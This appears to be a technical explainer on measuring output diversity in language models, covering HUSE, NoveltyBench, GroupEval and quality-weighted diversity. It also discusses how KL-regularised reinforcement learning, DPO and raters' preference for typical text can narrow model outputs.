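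The same thing can happen with temperature. If an evaluator of the headline model had measured quality at temperature 0.7 and diversity at 1.0, the scores would have been 0.92 and 0.95. These imply a HUSE of 0.87, about the level of the news sentences that the classifier could barely tell from human ones. The actual HUSE scores at the two temperatures were 0.26 and 0.53. To avoid this error, evaluators have to collect ratings and likelihoods at the same setting, which should be the one users will get.

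## Where does the combined test fail, and what is used in its place?

HUSE can show that a model's answers are too narrow, but it needs probabilities that many companies don't release, and it treats every change of wording as a new answer. Newer tests don't need probabilities, so they work with any model. They collect several outputs, group the ones that amount to the same answer, and count the groups. But the result depends on who or what does the grouping, and on which outputs are considered good enough to count.

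### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Hashimoto and colleagues point out that HUSE can show that a model is poor but not that it is good, because HUSE is an upper bound on the ideal score L*. In the ten-answer example, suppose a model gives each of the ten true answers 5% of the time and each of ten false answers 5% of the time. Every text then has the same likelihood, and if raters don't notice the false answers, every text also gets the same rating. The classifier can't tell the model's texts from human ones, so HUSE is 1. A judge who knew what people write would catch every false answer, so L* is 0.5.

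They also say that HUSE applies only to models whose sampling probabilities can be calculated. This limitation is much more serious now than it was in 2019.

The researchers could check the typicality ratings against real frequency only for short Reddit comments. Headlines needed more than 20 ratings each, and the number needed rises as models improve and their text becomes harder to tell from human text. At 20 ratings per text, comparing 100 human texts with 100 model texts takes 4,000 judgements.

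Averaging over more raters removes mistakes that differ from person to person, such as careless clicks, but not mistakes that most people share, such as missing the same false detail. The researchers' check on how many raters they needed shows how stable the score is, not whether it is right. Other evidence on crowd workers and open-ended text is mixed. Tevet and Berant's workers judged sets of responses quite accurately, but only with ten ratings per set.

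### Limits that follow from the method

The remaining limits are inferences from how HUSE works, not findings of the 2019 paper.

The need for likelihoods rules out many current assistants. An evaluator has to know how probable the model finds a text that a person wrote, and a company that provides only the model's replies doesn't reveal this. Models that reason before they answer create a second difficulty, even for someone with full access. The probability of an answer y is

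p(y) = Σ p(z) p(y | z),

where the sum runs over every chain of reasoning z that the model could write first. There are far too many to list. An evaluator could sample some chains and average the results, but if the reasoning usually settles on one answer, almost every sampled chain will give a human answer a probability close to zero. The estimate would then depend on rare chains that the sample probably missed.

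Likelihoods also treat two wordings of one answer as different texts. Suppose people give ten answers equally often, each in ten equally common wordings, making 100 texts at 1% each. The table compares two models with these people, assuming raters find all 100 texts equally typical.

| Model | Different answers | Total variation distance from people | HUSE-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all ten answers, each in one fixed wording | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
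| Gives one answer, in all ten wordings | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Most users would care much more about the second model's fault, but both models have the same HUSE-D score. The football headline that the model almost never wrote is a real example, since it reports the same news as the model's own headline.

Long texts cause the opposite problem. Suppose a model nearly always tells the same story and gives all other plots a combined probability of one in a million. A human story with a different plot then loses about 13.8 from its total log-likelihood. HUSE divides by length, so the loss is about 0.03 per word in a 500-word story, which ordinary differences in wording would hide. In a ten-word headline, it would be about 1.4 per word. HUSE has been useful for single sentences, but dividing by length makes it a poor way to detect repeated plots in stories.

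Errors in the quality score also affect HUSE-D, because it is calculated by subtracting HUSE-Q. A quality problem that raters miss can therefore appear as a diversity problem. Suppose a model gives one particular false answer half the time and otherwise gives the ten true answers equally often. If raters spot the false answer, HUSE-Q is 0.5 and HUSE-D is 1. If they miss it, HUSE-Q rises to 1, but the false answer is still detectable from the likelihoods, so HUSE stays at 0.5 and HUSE-D falls to 0.5, even though the model is the same.

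Finally, HUSE needs a reference distribution, and the right one for an assistant is often unclear. Hashimoto and colleagues note that the reference can come from experts instead of people in general, but someone still has to choose. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the best car to get in 2023, eight people named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five replies that the researchers print. The model looks far too narrow compared with the group, but quite normal compared with any one of those people, who would probably have repeated their own answer if asked again.

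### A later use: training a headline writer

At least one later paper, Kang and Hashimoto's *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020), used HUSE to compare ways of training and sampling from a headline-generation model. Hashimoto also led the work on HUSE, so this isn't an independent check of the test.

They wanted to stop the model from inventing facts. Standard training minimises the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each reference text. This loss has no upper limit, so the model has to give some probability to every headline in the training data, including bad ones. The researchers read 300 headlines and found that 35% contained a detail missing from the text the model receives, such as the day of the week. A model can only make such headlines probable by learning to make up details.

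Total variation distance is less sensitive to bad examples, because no single text can add an unlimited penalty, but it is hard to minimise directly. Kang and Hashimoto's method, loss truncation, approximates it in three steps:

1. Train the model on all the data in the usual way.
2. Keep a record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples, and use it to find the cut-off for a chosen fraction with the highest losses.
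3. Continue training, but skip every example above the cut-off.

"Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation" proposes dropping the training examples with the highest loss. It proves that the loss on the remaining examples still limits the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the reference distribution. It also reports that the method got higher HUSE scores than standard training did with beam search, ordinary sampling or two methods that sample only from the most probable words.

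A high loss is an imperfect sign of a bad headline. More than 80% of the headlines with the very highest losses contained unsupported details, but the rest didn't, so skipping high-loss headlines also removes some good, unusual ones. This is a reason to judge the method with a test that includes diversity, since people rating headlines one at a time wouldn't notice that these were missing.

The 35% figure also shows how a flawed reference affects L*. A model that matched the other 65% of headlines perfectly and never invented anything would have an L* of 0.65, while one that made up details exactly as the reference headlines do would have an L* of 1.

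### NoveltyBench

NoveltyBench, a test by Zhang and colleagues, needs only a model's outputs, not its likelihoods. It has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o to select requests from those conversations that allow different answers. For each prompt, they draw ten outputs at temperature 1.

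The next step is to group outputs that are the same answer, meaning that a user would not benefit from seeing both. A story with the same plot and new character names goes in the same group as the original. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by this standard, then trained a small language model on 1,000 of them to predict the labels. Software compares each output in turn with one randomly chosen member of each existing group. The output joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does.

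The number of groups is the distinctness score. A second score, utility, also takes quality into account. It imagines a user who reads the outputs in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p, which the researchers call patience and set at 0.8. For k outputs,

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the quality of output i on a scale from 1 to 10 and the sum includes only outputs that start a new group. A repeat therefore adds nothing, however good it is. The quality scores come from a reward model, so they are still pointwise ratings.

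In the ten-answer example, suppose every answer has a quality of 9. Over ten outputs, model A gives 6.5 different answers on average and has a utility of 6.9, while model B gives one answer and has a utility of 2.0. If patience is zero, only the first output counts and both models score 9, which is the usual pointwise result.

The researchers tested 20 models. The table shows some of their results.

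| Model | Different answers in ten outputs | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Among Google's Gemma models, the larger ones gave fewer different answers and had lower utility. When the researchers counted only the first output, the larger models did better, but they did worse relative to the smaller ones as patience rose. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of all 20 models but had lower utility than GPT-4o, which shows why distinctness alone isn't enough. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

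Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. They all worked or studied at the same institution, yet their answers were more varied than those of most leading models. Rephrasing the prompt or telling the model to be original helped only slightly. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one worked better, and brought the three models tested roughly level with the researchers. But this doesn't add any variety to the first answers that new users get.

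The weakest part of the test is the classifier used to identify which answers match. It agreed with the researchers' labels on 79% of 100 unseen pairs according to the main text, but 71% according to an appendix. With so few pairs, chance could move either figure by eight or nine points. The researchers supplied the labels themselves, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that ordinary users would group the answers the same way.

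### GroupEval

GroupEval replaces the trained classifier with a general-purpose language model that reads a whole set of outputs. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) introduced it for diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill in several at each step instead of generating one token at a time. HUSE would be awkward to use here because a text's probability is a sum over all the orders in which the model could have filled in the blanks.

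Researchers usually judge these models with two automatic scores. Perplexity, computed by another language model, is low when each word of the generated text is easy to predict. Token entropy measures how varied the words are within each text. Researchers compute both scores for each output separately, then average each score across outputs.

Amin and colleagues prove that a model needs at most two outputs to achieve the best possible trade-off between any two such averages. This extends the earlier argument that one answer is enough to maximise one average. Each possible output can be plotted as a point, with one score on each axis. A model's two averages are a weighted average of these points, so they must fall on or inside a rubber band stretched around them. The best trade-offs lie on the band, and any point on a straight stretch of it is a mixture of the outputs at the two ends. A developer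 who looked for low perplexity and required a minimum token entropy could therefore end up with a model that alternates between two fluent documents. Scoring with a better model wouldn't prevent this.

In GroupEval, a judge model sees eight outputs from one model in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. It scores each for readability, coherence, substance and freedom from repetition or breakdown. The average, on a scale from 0 to 10, is the quality score. The judge also sorts the valid outputs into kinds. A new topic or purpose makes a new kind, but a paraphrase or a change of names doesn't. The diversity score is

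10 × (V/n) × (−Σ pₖ log pₖ)/log n,

where n is the number of outputs, V is the number that are valid and pₖ is the share of valid outputs in kind k. Eight outputs of the same kind score 0, an even split between two kinds scores 3.3, and eight different kinds score 10. If four outputs are all different and the other four are unreadable, the score is also 3.3, which is why it has to be read alongside the quality score.

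In the ten-answer example, model B would score 0 and model A would average about 7.9. A model with a hundred equally likely answers would average 9.8, and one with a thousand would average close to 10. As Amin and colleagues point out, a set of eight can show that a model repeats itself, but a high score doesn't mean that the model covers everything people might write.

They found that the usual scores did not detect repetition when they compared a diffusion model called MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a later model trained to work in fewer steps. DiDi-Instruct had better perplexity in all eight comparisons, by a factor of 1.5 to 4.7. The judge rated MDLM's outputs as more diverse in all eight, scoring them 6.6 against 2.0 in one case, and never rated their quality lower. The researchers noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible text. A repeated chunk is easy to predict, which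 improves perplexity, and it can contain enough different words to keep token entropy high.

Token entropy can also fall when diversity rises. The researchers sampled MDLM at a temperature of 0.9 and with less precise random numbers, which makes rare tokens appear less often. At all four step counts in their main comparison, token entropy fell but the judge's diversity score rose. With 16 steps, the variety among the valid outputs in a set of eight rose from the equivalent of 4.7 equally common kinds to 5.7.

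This looks like the opposite of the result in the HUSE headline study, where a lower temperature sharply reduced diversity. The difference may arise because diffusion models fill in several tokens at once and draw each one independently, so a model asked for a city could combine "New" with "Angeles". Lowering the temperature removes some of this excess randomness, which may leave more texts with a recognisable subject.

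Nobody has yet checked whether people would sort the outputs as the judge does, and Amin and colleagues describe human calibration as an open task. It is clearly needed, because the judge models disagree with each other. Correlations between different judges' rankings of the same MDLM settings were 0.90 to 0.95 for quality, but 0.48 to 0.90 for diversity. On one batch of DiDi-Instruct outputs, written in 256 steps, three judges gave diversity scores of 5.1, 5.3 and 9.2. On a batch written in only four steps, the same judges gave 0, 1.8 and 9.2, partly because they disagreed about whether such poor text was valid. The main tests also used small models that wrote web text without a prompt, so they don't show how well GroupEval would work on an assistant's answers to a question.

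### Counting only good answers

NoveltyBench and GroupEval both withhold credit from bad outputs, and this can reverse a conclusion about which model is more diverse. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposes measuring effective semantic diversity, which in its simplest form is the number of different valid outputs divided by the number of attempts.

The researchers mostly used computer programs, because software can check them without a human or a model as judge. They wrote 108 open-ended tasks that describe an input but not what to do with it, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input. Two programs count as the same if they return the same results for every test input. For 100 creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, scored the quality of the stories and how similar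 they were.

The table compares preference-trained models with models that had only supervised fine-tuning. The figures are Cohen's d, and positive values mean the preference-trained models scored higher.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |

Preference training appears to reduce diversity in the first row and increase it in the second. The increase was larger for models trained with reinforcement learning. For programs, the gain from DPO alone wasn't statistically significant.

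Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models generally produced duplicates more often. But they also wrote so many more valid programs that the total number of different ones still went up.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how many attempts the user makes. Suppose model C writes a working program 25% of the time, with 100 different working programs equally likely, while model D writes a working program 90% of the time but can produce only 15 different ones.

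| Attempts | Different working programs from model C | Different working programs from model D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 32 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| 200 | 39.4 | 15.0 |

At 32 attempts, the number used in the study, model D looks more diverse than model C. By about 65 attempts the two are level, and after that model D produces almost nothing new. Model D is the better choice for someone who wants a few ideas, while a company that generates thousands of programs as training data would get far more variety from model C. A test with a fixed number of attempts measures how many different good answers a user is likely to see, which isn't the same as how many the model can give.

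The result also depends on the researchers' threshold for passing. For programs this threshold is low, since a program that only counts the items in its input would pass. The pairwise version of the measure has another problem, because the formula as printed treats a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken programs would score 0.52, while one that wrote 32 copies of the working program would score 0.

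Stories have no fixed quality bar. The measure multiplies the difference between two stories by the quality of each. If average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the product of the two quality scores rises from 0.25 to 0.64. The stories could then become 60% less different and still score slightly higher. So the score may rise only because the stories are better.

Studies that take quality into account can still produce conflicting results. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, larger models had somewhat higher effective diversity than smaller ones in the same family, for both programs and stories. In NoveltyBench, the smallest Gemma model had the highest utility in its family. The studies used different tasks and combined quality with diversity in different ways, so neither result shows whether larger models are generally more or less diverse.

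## What happens when pointwise ratings become the training signal?

When developers train a model to earn high ratings, the average rating becomes the training goal as well as the measurement. Keeping several equally good answers does not raise that average, and if raters score one of them slightly higher, the model can raise its average by dropping the rest. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which counteracts this loss of diversity. How much diversity survives depends on the size of the penalty, the starting model and how outputs are sampled during training.

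### From ratings to a reward

Developers can use ratings directly as rewards, but more often they train a reward model on pairwise choices. Kirk and colleagues, who trained theirs on about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, note that such a model can in theory learn any consistent ranking of outputs. But it cannot learn anything beyond a ranking of single outputs.

Either way, the reward r(x, y) depends on one prompt x and one response y. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's output distribution p to increase Σ p(y) r(x, y). This is the earlier formula for the expected rating with r in place of q, so a model that always gives the highest-reward answer is again one of the optima.

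### What the KL penalty preserves

With the penalty, the objective becomes

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(x, y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y)),

where p₀ is the starting distribution, usually that of the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the KL divergence, which is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves away. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into two parts. One favours high entropy, and the other favours answers that the starting model already found likely. So the only part of the objective that favours variety comes from the penalty, which contains no information from raters.

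The distribution that maximises J is

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p*), where the last term is the KL divergence from p* instead of p₀. A KL divergence can't be negative, so J is highest when p equals p*.

In the ten-answer example, suppose training starts from model A, which gives each answer 10% of the time. If all ten rewards are equal, the exponentials cancel and the distribution stays uniform, whatever the value of β. If one answer instead has a reward of 4.6 and the others 4.5, the favoured answer's share becomes exp(0.1/β) / (exp(0.1/β) + 9).

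| β | Share of the favoured answer | Average reward | Different answers in ten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 4.510 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 11% | 4.511 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 4.523 | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 4.545 | 5.2 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 4.594 | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 4.600 | 1.0 |

The change is abrupt because the penalty for losing all variety is limited. Giving only the favoured answer raises the average reward by 0.09 and incurs a penalty of β log 10, or about 2.3β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.23, more than twice the gain. At β = 0.02 it is 0.046, so even complete collapse scores better than staying uniform.

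If the rewards come from pairwise choices, a gap of 0.1 means that people prefer the favoured answer 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.02, the model gives that answer 94% of the time. Errors in the reward model can also make the model strongly favour one answer when people have no preference. Suppose ten answers are equally good, but the reward model's scores for them vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top two scores will be about 0.05 apart on average, and at β = 0.02 a gap of that size makes the first answer nearly 15 times as likely as the second.

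GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from this formula that diversity loss is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set. They describe β = 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as another with the same starting probability. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, so values from different systems aren't directly comparable. The abstract of the paper's conference version is more cautious than the title, and says that common settings "tend to" produce concentrated distributions.

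*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* uses the same formula to reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because if the starting model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is weak. At β = 0.01 in the table, the other nine answers have a combined probability of 0.04%, so a user would need about 2,450 requests on average to see one of them.

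A stronger penalty doesn't always increase variety either, because it also favours the starting model's preferences. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the starting model was 6.7 times as likely to give an answer with a reward of 0.75 as one with a reward of 1. The optimal model gives both answers equally often only when β is about 0.13. The lower-reward answer dominates when β is larger, and the higher-reward answer dominates when it is smaller.

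If two answers have equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio between their probabilities. The penalty therefore preserves any narrowness the model acquired earlier. The reasoning line of Olmo 3 models, for example, had lost most of its variety of meaning by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and no choice of β would have restored that variety among answers with equal rewards.

### Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum

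DPO aims for the same distribution, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. It rearranges the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the training procedure compares two of them. For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, DPO minimises

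−log σ(β log(p(y₁)/p₀(y₁)) − β log(p(y₂)/p₀(y₂))).

This is the reward model's training loss from the first section, with scores computed from the language model. Given unlimited comparisons covering all ten answers, an answer preferred 52.5% of the time would again end up with a 94% share at β = 0.02. Limited data can narrow the model further. If one answer happens to win every comparison in the data, the loss keeps falling as the model moves more probability to that answer, at any value of β.

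### How training can narrow the distribution even among ties

The formula describes the optimum that perfect training would reach. In practice, training samples outputs and adjusts the model a little at a time, and it can lose answers that the optimum would keep.

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) study an idealised version of this process without a penalty and show that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly. A simple example is an update that multiplies each answer's probability by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, and then rescales. After t steps, the distribution is the one the formula gives for β = 1/(ηt), so training for longer has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu conclude that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse,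 and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

That idealised update preserves exact ties, but ordinary training can break them because the model learns only from the answers it produces. An answer it gives more often gets more reinforcement, which makes it more frequent still. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) calls this a rich-get-richer loop.

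The simplest case is a model with one adjustable score per answer, where a higher score means a higher probability. On average, each update changes an answer's score in proportion to

p(y) × (r(y) − average reward).

Suppose the model gives answer 1 half the time, answer 2 30% of the time and nonsense 20% of the time. Both answers earn a reward of 1 and nonsense earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. Training pushes each answer up by its probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for answer 1 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for answer 2. Answer 1's lead therefore grows, although raters consider the two equally good. The push disappears once the model stops writing nonsense, because every output then earns the average, but much of the variety may be gone by then. Even if the two answers start equally likely, chance can put one ahead in an early batch, and training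 then widens the gap.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested a case much like this one. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to answer with either 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the model formatted it correctly, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of β. Most runs reached an average reward close to 1, yet in all but one the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most runs settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred. The formula could explain those runs if the starting preference was strong, but not the runs that settled on 2, since equal rewards should leave the starting ratio unchanged.

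Their remedy adjusts the reward for every answer above a quality threshold. It removes the original reward gaps among these answers and gives each one a bonus, which is larger the less likely the starting model was to give that answer. At the optimum, all the good answers are equally likely. With this change, many runs learned to give 1 and 2 almost equally often.

Shekhawat and colleagues ran a cleaner test without a language model. A program started in the corner of a square and chose where to stop, and its reward was the height of the landscape at that point. The landscape had four equally high peaks. They trained the program with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that draws several outputs at a time and scores each one relative to the others. After training, the program always stopped near the same peak, with an average reward of 6.96, close to the peaks' height of about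 7.1. Dividing its stops equally among the four peaks would have given the same average reward.

The KL penalty may do little to bring lost answers back. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, a study of image generators, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that training calculates the penalty from the model's current outputs. Once the model stops producing some kind of image, the penalty no longer pushes it to start again. For example, if an answer's probability has fallen to one in a thousand, a batch of 16 outputs will almost never include it.

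### Comparing models before and after preference training

The early controlled comparison is Kirk and colleagues' 2023 study. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then trained it further by reinforcement learning with β = 0.05. Because the second model started from the first, differences between them come from the second stage. The researchers sampled summaries at temperature 1 and measured their variety in three ways:

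- the share of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length;
- the average difference in meaning, according to embeddings;
- how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other and how rarely one implied another, according to a language model.

GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones more often after the model was trained with reinforcement learning than before. The sharp fall in per-input diversity mentioned earlier was in wording and meaning, with no meaningful difference on the measure based on contradictions. The researchers repeated the comparison with OPT, another family of models from Meta, at five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The preference-trained OPT models produced less varied outputs on all three measures, and size made little difference.

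The study also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and returns the one with the highest reward. Across different posts, these summaries were at least about as varied in wording and meaning as the fine-tuned model's ordinary output. The reward model alone therefore doesn't explain why reinforcement learning made summaries of different posts more alike. Best-of-16 can still considerably narrow the output for a single prompt. In the ten-answer example, 16 draws from model A would include the slightly better answer 81% of the time, and the user would see that answer whenever they did.

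However, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity for models trained to follow general instructions. They suspect their measures are at fault, because the measures suit short texts and preference-trained models also write longer replies. When they varied β from 0.01 to 1, stronger penalties reduced the variety of summaries for each post. The formula predicts the opposite if the starting model is the more varied one, so these models had probably not reached the optimum. The formula therefore shows what the objective favours but doesn't reliably predict the outcome of a particular training run.

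### Later evidence, including models that are too diverse

Later studies have examined the training stages separately. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) found that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another language model labelled eight features of each story, such as genre, location and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones. Developers of released models often combine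 several kinds of training, so this comparison can't show which kind caused the loss of variety. But when Springer and colleagues trained models themselves using only supervised fine-tuning, the models lost more variety the more examples they trained on.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han tested four small instruction-tuned models from Google and Alibaba and report that more fine-tuning data brings a model's diversity closer to people's. They measure this by the collision ratio, the model's collision probability divided by that of human answers. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally diverse, and a higher ratio means the model repeats itself more than people do.

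On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers measured how similar programs were in structure, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too narrow and others too diverse. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. The human programs were all accepted solutions, so some of the models' extra variety may have been mistakes. But Skobelev and colleagues also trained small models on artificial languages with known probabilities, and those models could also end up too narrow or too diverse.

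They prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed √KL, where KL is the divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If people give ten answers equally often and this divergence is 0.01, the model's collision probability is at most 0.2, the value for five equally likely answers.

The two studies are compatible if fine-tuning teaches a model the diversity of its training data. Survey answers from thousands of people are varied, and Springer and colleagues suspect that instruction data contain a narrow range of responses. Supervised fine-tuning has a target distribution, and the model gets closer to it with more data from that distribution. Preference training has no such target for diversity. More comparisons make the estimated rewards more accurate, but the optimal policy still magnifies any differences between those rewards.

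Pointwise ratings can miss excess diversity too. Suppose 80% of people would choose the first of two survey answers, and a model chooses each half the time. Either answer is reasonable by itself, so a rater who sees only one has no reason to object.

### Why reward curves and win rates give no warning

Developers usually watch the average reward during training. Training optimizes for this average, so it rises or stays level as the model's answers become less varied. In the ten-answer table above, the average reward rises steadily while the number of different answers falls.

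For example, GX-Chen and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a reward model, then tested it on creative prompts.

| Training method | Reward in training | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 10.94 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar algorithm | 15.56 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
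| RLOO with the likelihood adjustment (forward KL version) | 15.33 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

With the two ordinary methods, reward rose by more than a third while variety of meaning fell by about an eighth. A developer who tracked only word sequences would have concluded that the outputs had become more varied. The loss was mild, since the fall in distinct answers was well within the margin of error. The last row shows that a high reward doesn't require fewer distinct answers, although the adjustment didn't restore variety of meaning.

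Win rates have the same limitation. With the 52.5% preference used above, a model trained at β = 0.02 would beat its starting version in 52.1% of comparisons, which a developer would read as a small improvement.

Most developers also track the KL divergence, which responds to a collapse. But it measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, so it can't distinguish a loss of variety from an improvement. Suppose one model starts with ten equally likely good answers and ends with one. Another starts by writing nonsense 90% of the time and giving each of ten good answers 1% of the time, and ends by giving each good answer 10% of the time. The KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3, for both, even though only the first model lost any good answers.

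Developers could detect diversity loss with little extra work by comparing outputs they already have. GRPO, for instance, draws a group of outputs for each prompt at every update, so developers could estimate the collision probability from the share of matching pairs. The standard reward does not use this information because each output's score does not depend on what the others contain.

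## Are human ratings only blind to diversity, or biased against it?

Average ratings don't measure diversity, and they may also be biased against it if raters score familiar answers higher than equally good unfamiliar ones. People tend to rate predictable text more highly, but researchers haven't yet separated familiarity from quality well enough to tell how much of this is bias.

In the ten-answer example, raters who are only blind to diversity give all ten answers 4.5. If they also favour familiar text, they might give the most common answer 4.6 and an equally good but unusual one 4.4, so a model's score would rise as it dropped the unusual answers.

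*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency typicality bias and argues that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. The paper draws on findings from psychology, such as that people like things more when they have seen them before, and that easy-to-read text seems truer and better. In HUSE, raters judge directly how typical a text is, whereas the concern here is that typicality affects their ratings of quality.

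### How a preference for familiar text narrows a model

*Verbalized Sampling* treats the reward as the sum of three parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p₀(y) + ε(x).

The first term is the true quality of response y to prompt x. In the second, p₀(y) is the probability the starting model gives y, and α is the strength of the bias. The starting model learned to predict a huge amount of text, so its probabilities are a rough measure of how typical a response is. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt.

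Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best distribution is proportional to p₀(y) exp(r(x, y)/β), as the previous section showed. The bias contributes the factor

exp(α log p₀(y)/β) = p₀(y)^(α/β),

and the noise cancels because it multiplies every answer's probability by the same amount. The optimum is therefore proportional to

p₀(y)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers have the same true quality, the exponential is the same for all of them, so only p₀(y)^γ affects their relative probabilities. Their starting proportions stay the same when there is no bias (γ = 1), but any bias makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. This has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/γ.

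Suppose a starting model gives one of ten equally good answers 20% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other nine.

| γ | Share of the most common answer | Different answers in ten requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 20% | 6.3 |
| 2 | 36% | 5.7 |
| 3 | 56% | 4.6 |
| 5 | 86% | 2.3 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 1.0 |

If the starting model gave all ten answers equally often, as model A does, typicality bias would have no effect, because every answer would get the same bonus. The bias can only magnify an existing imbalance. But it favours common answers on every prompt, whereas random errors in a reward model might favour a common answer to one prompt and a rare answer to another.

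### Do raters prefer familiar text?

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the response with the higher likelihood tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They measured likelihood with two large base models. In a second test, they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

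| Base model | Pairs | Estimated α (standard error) | Rise in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874 with equal correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 (0.05) | 28 points |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 (0.05) | 29 points |

The last column compares a response whose likelihood advantage is one standard deviation below average with one whose advantage is one standard deviation above. All four estimates are many standard errors above zero, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

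Quality is a more plausible confounder. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer, better organised or more complete, and a base model may also assign a higher probability to that response. Holding correctness fixed doesn't remove these differences, so the estimates of α probably combine typicality bias with a reasonable preference for better writing.

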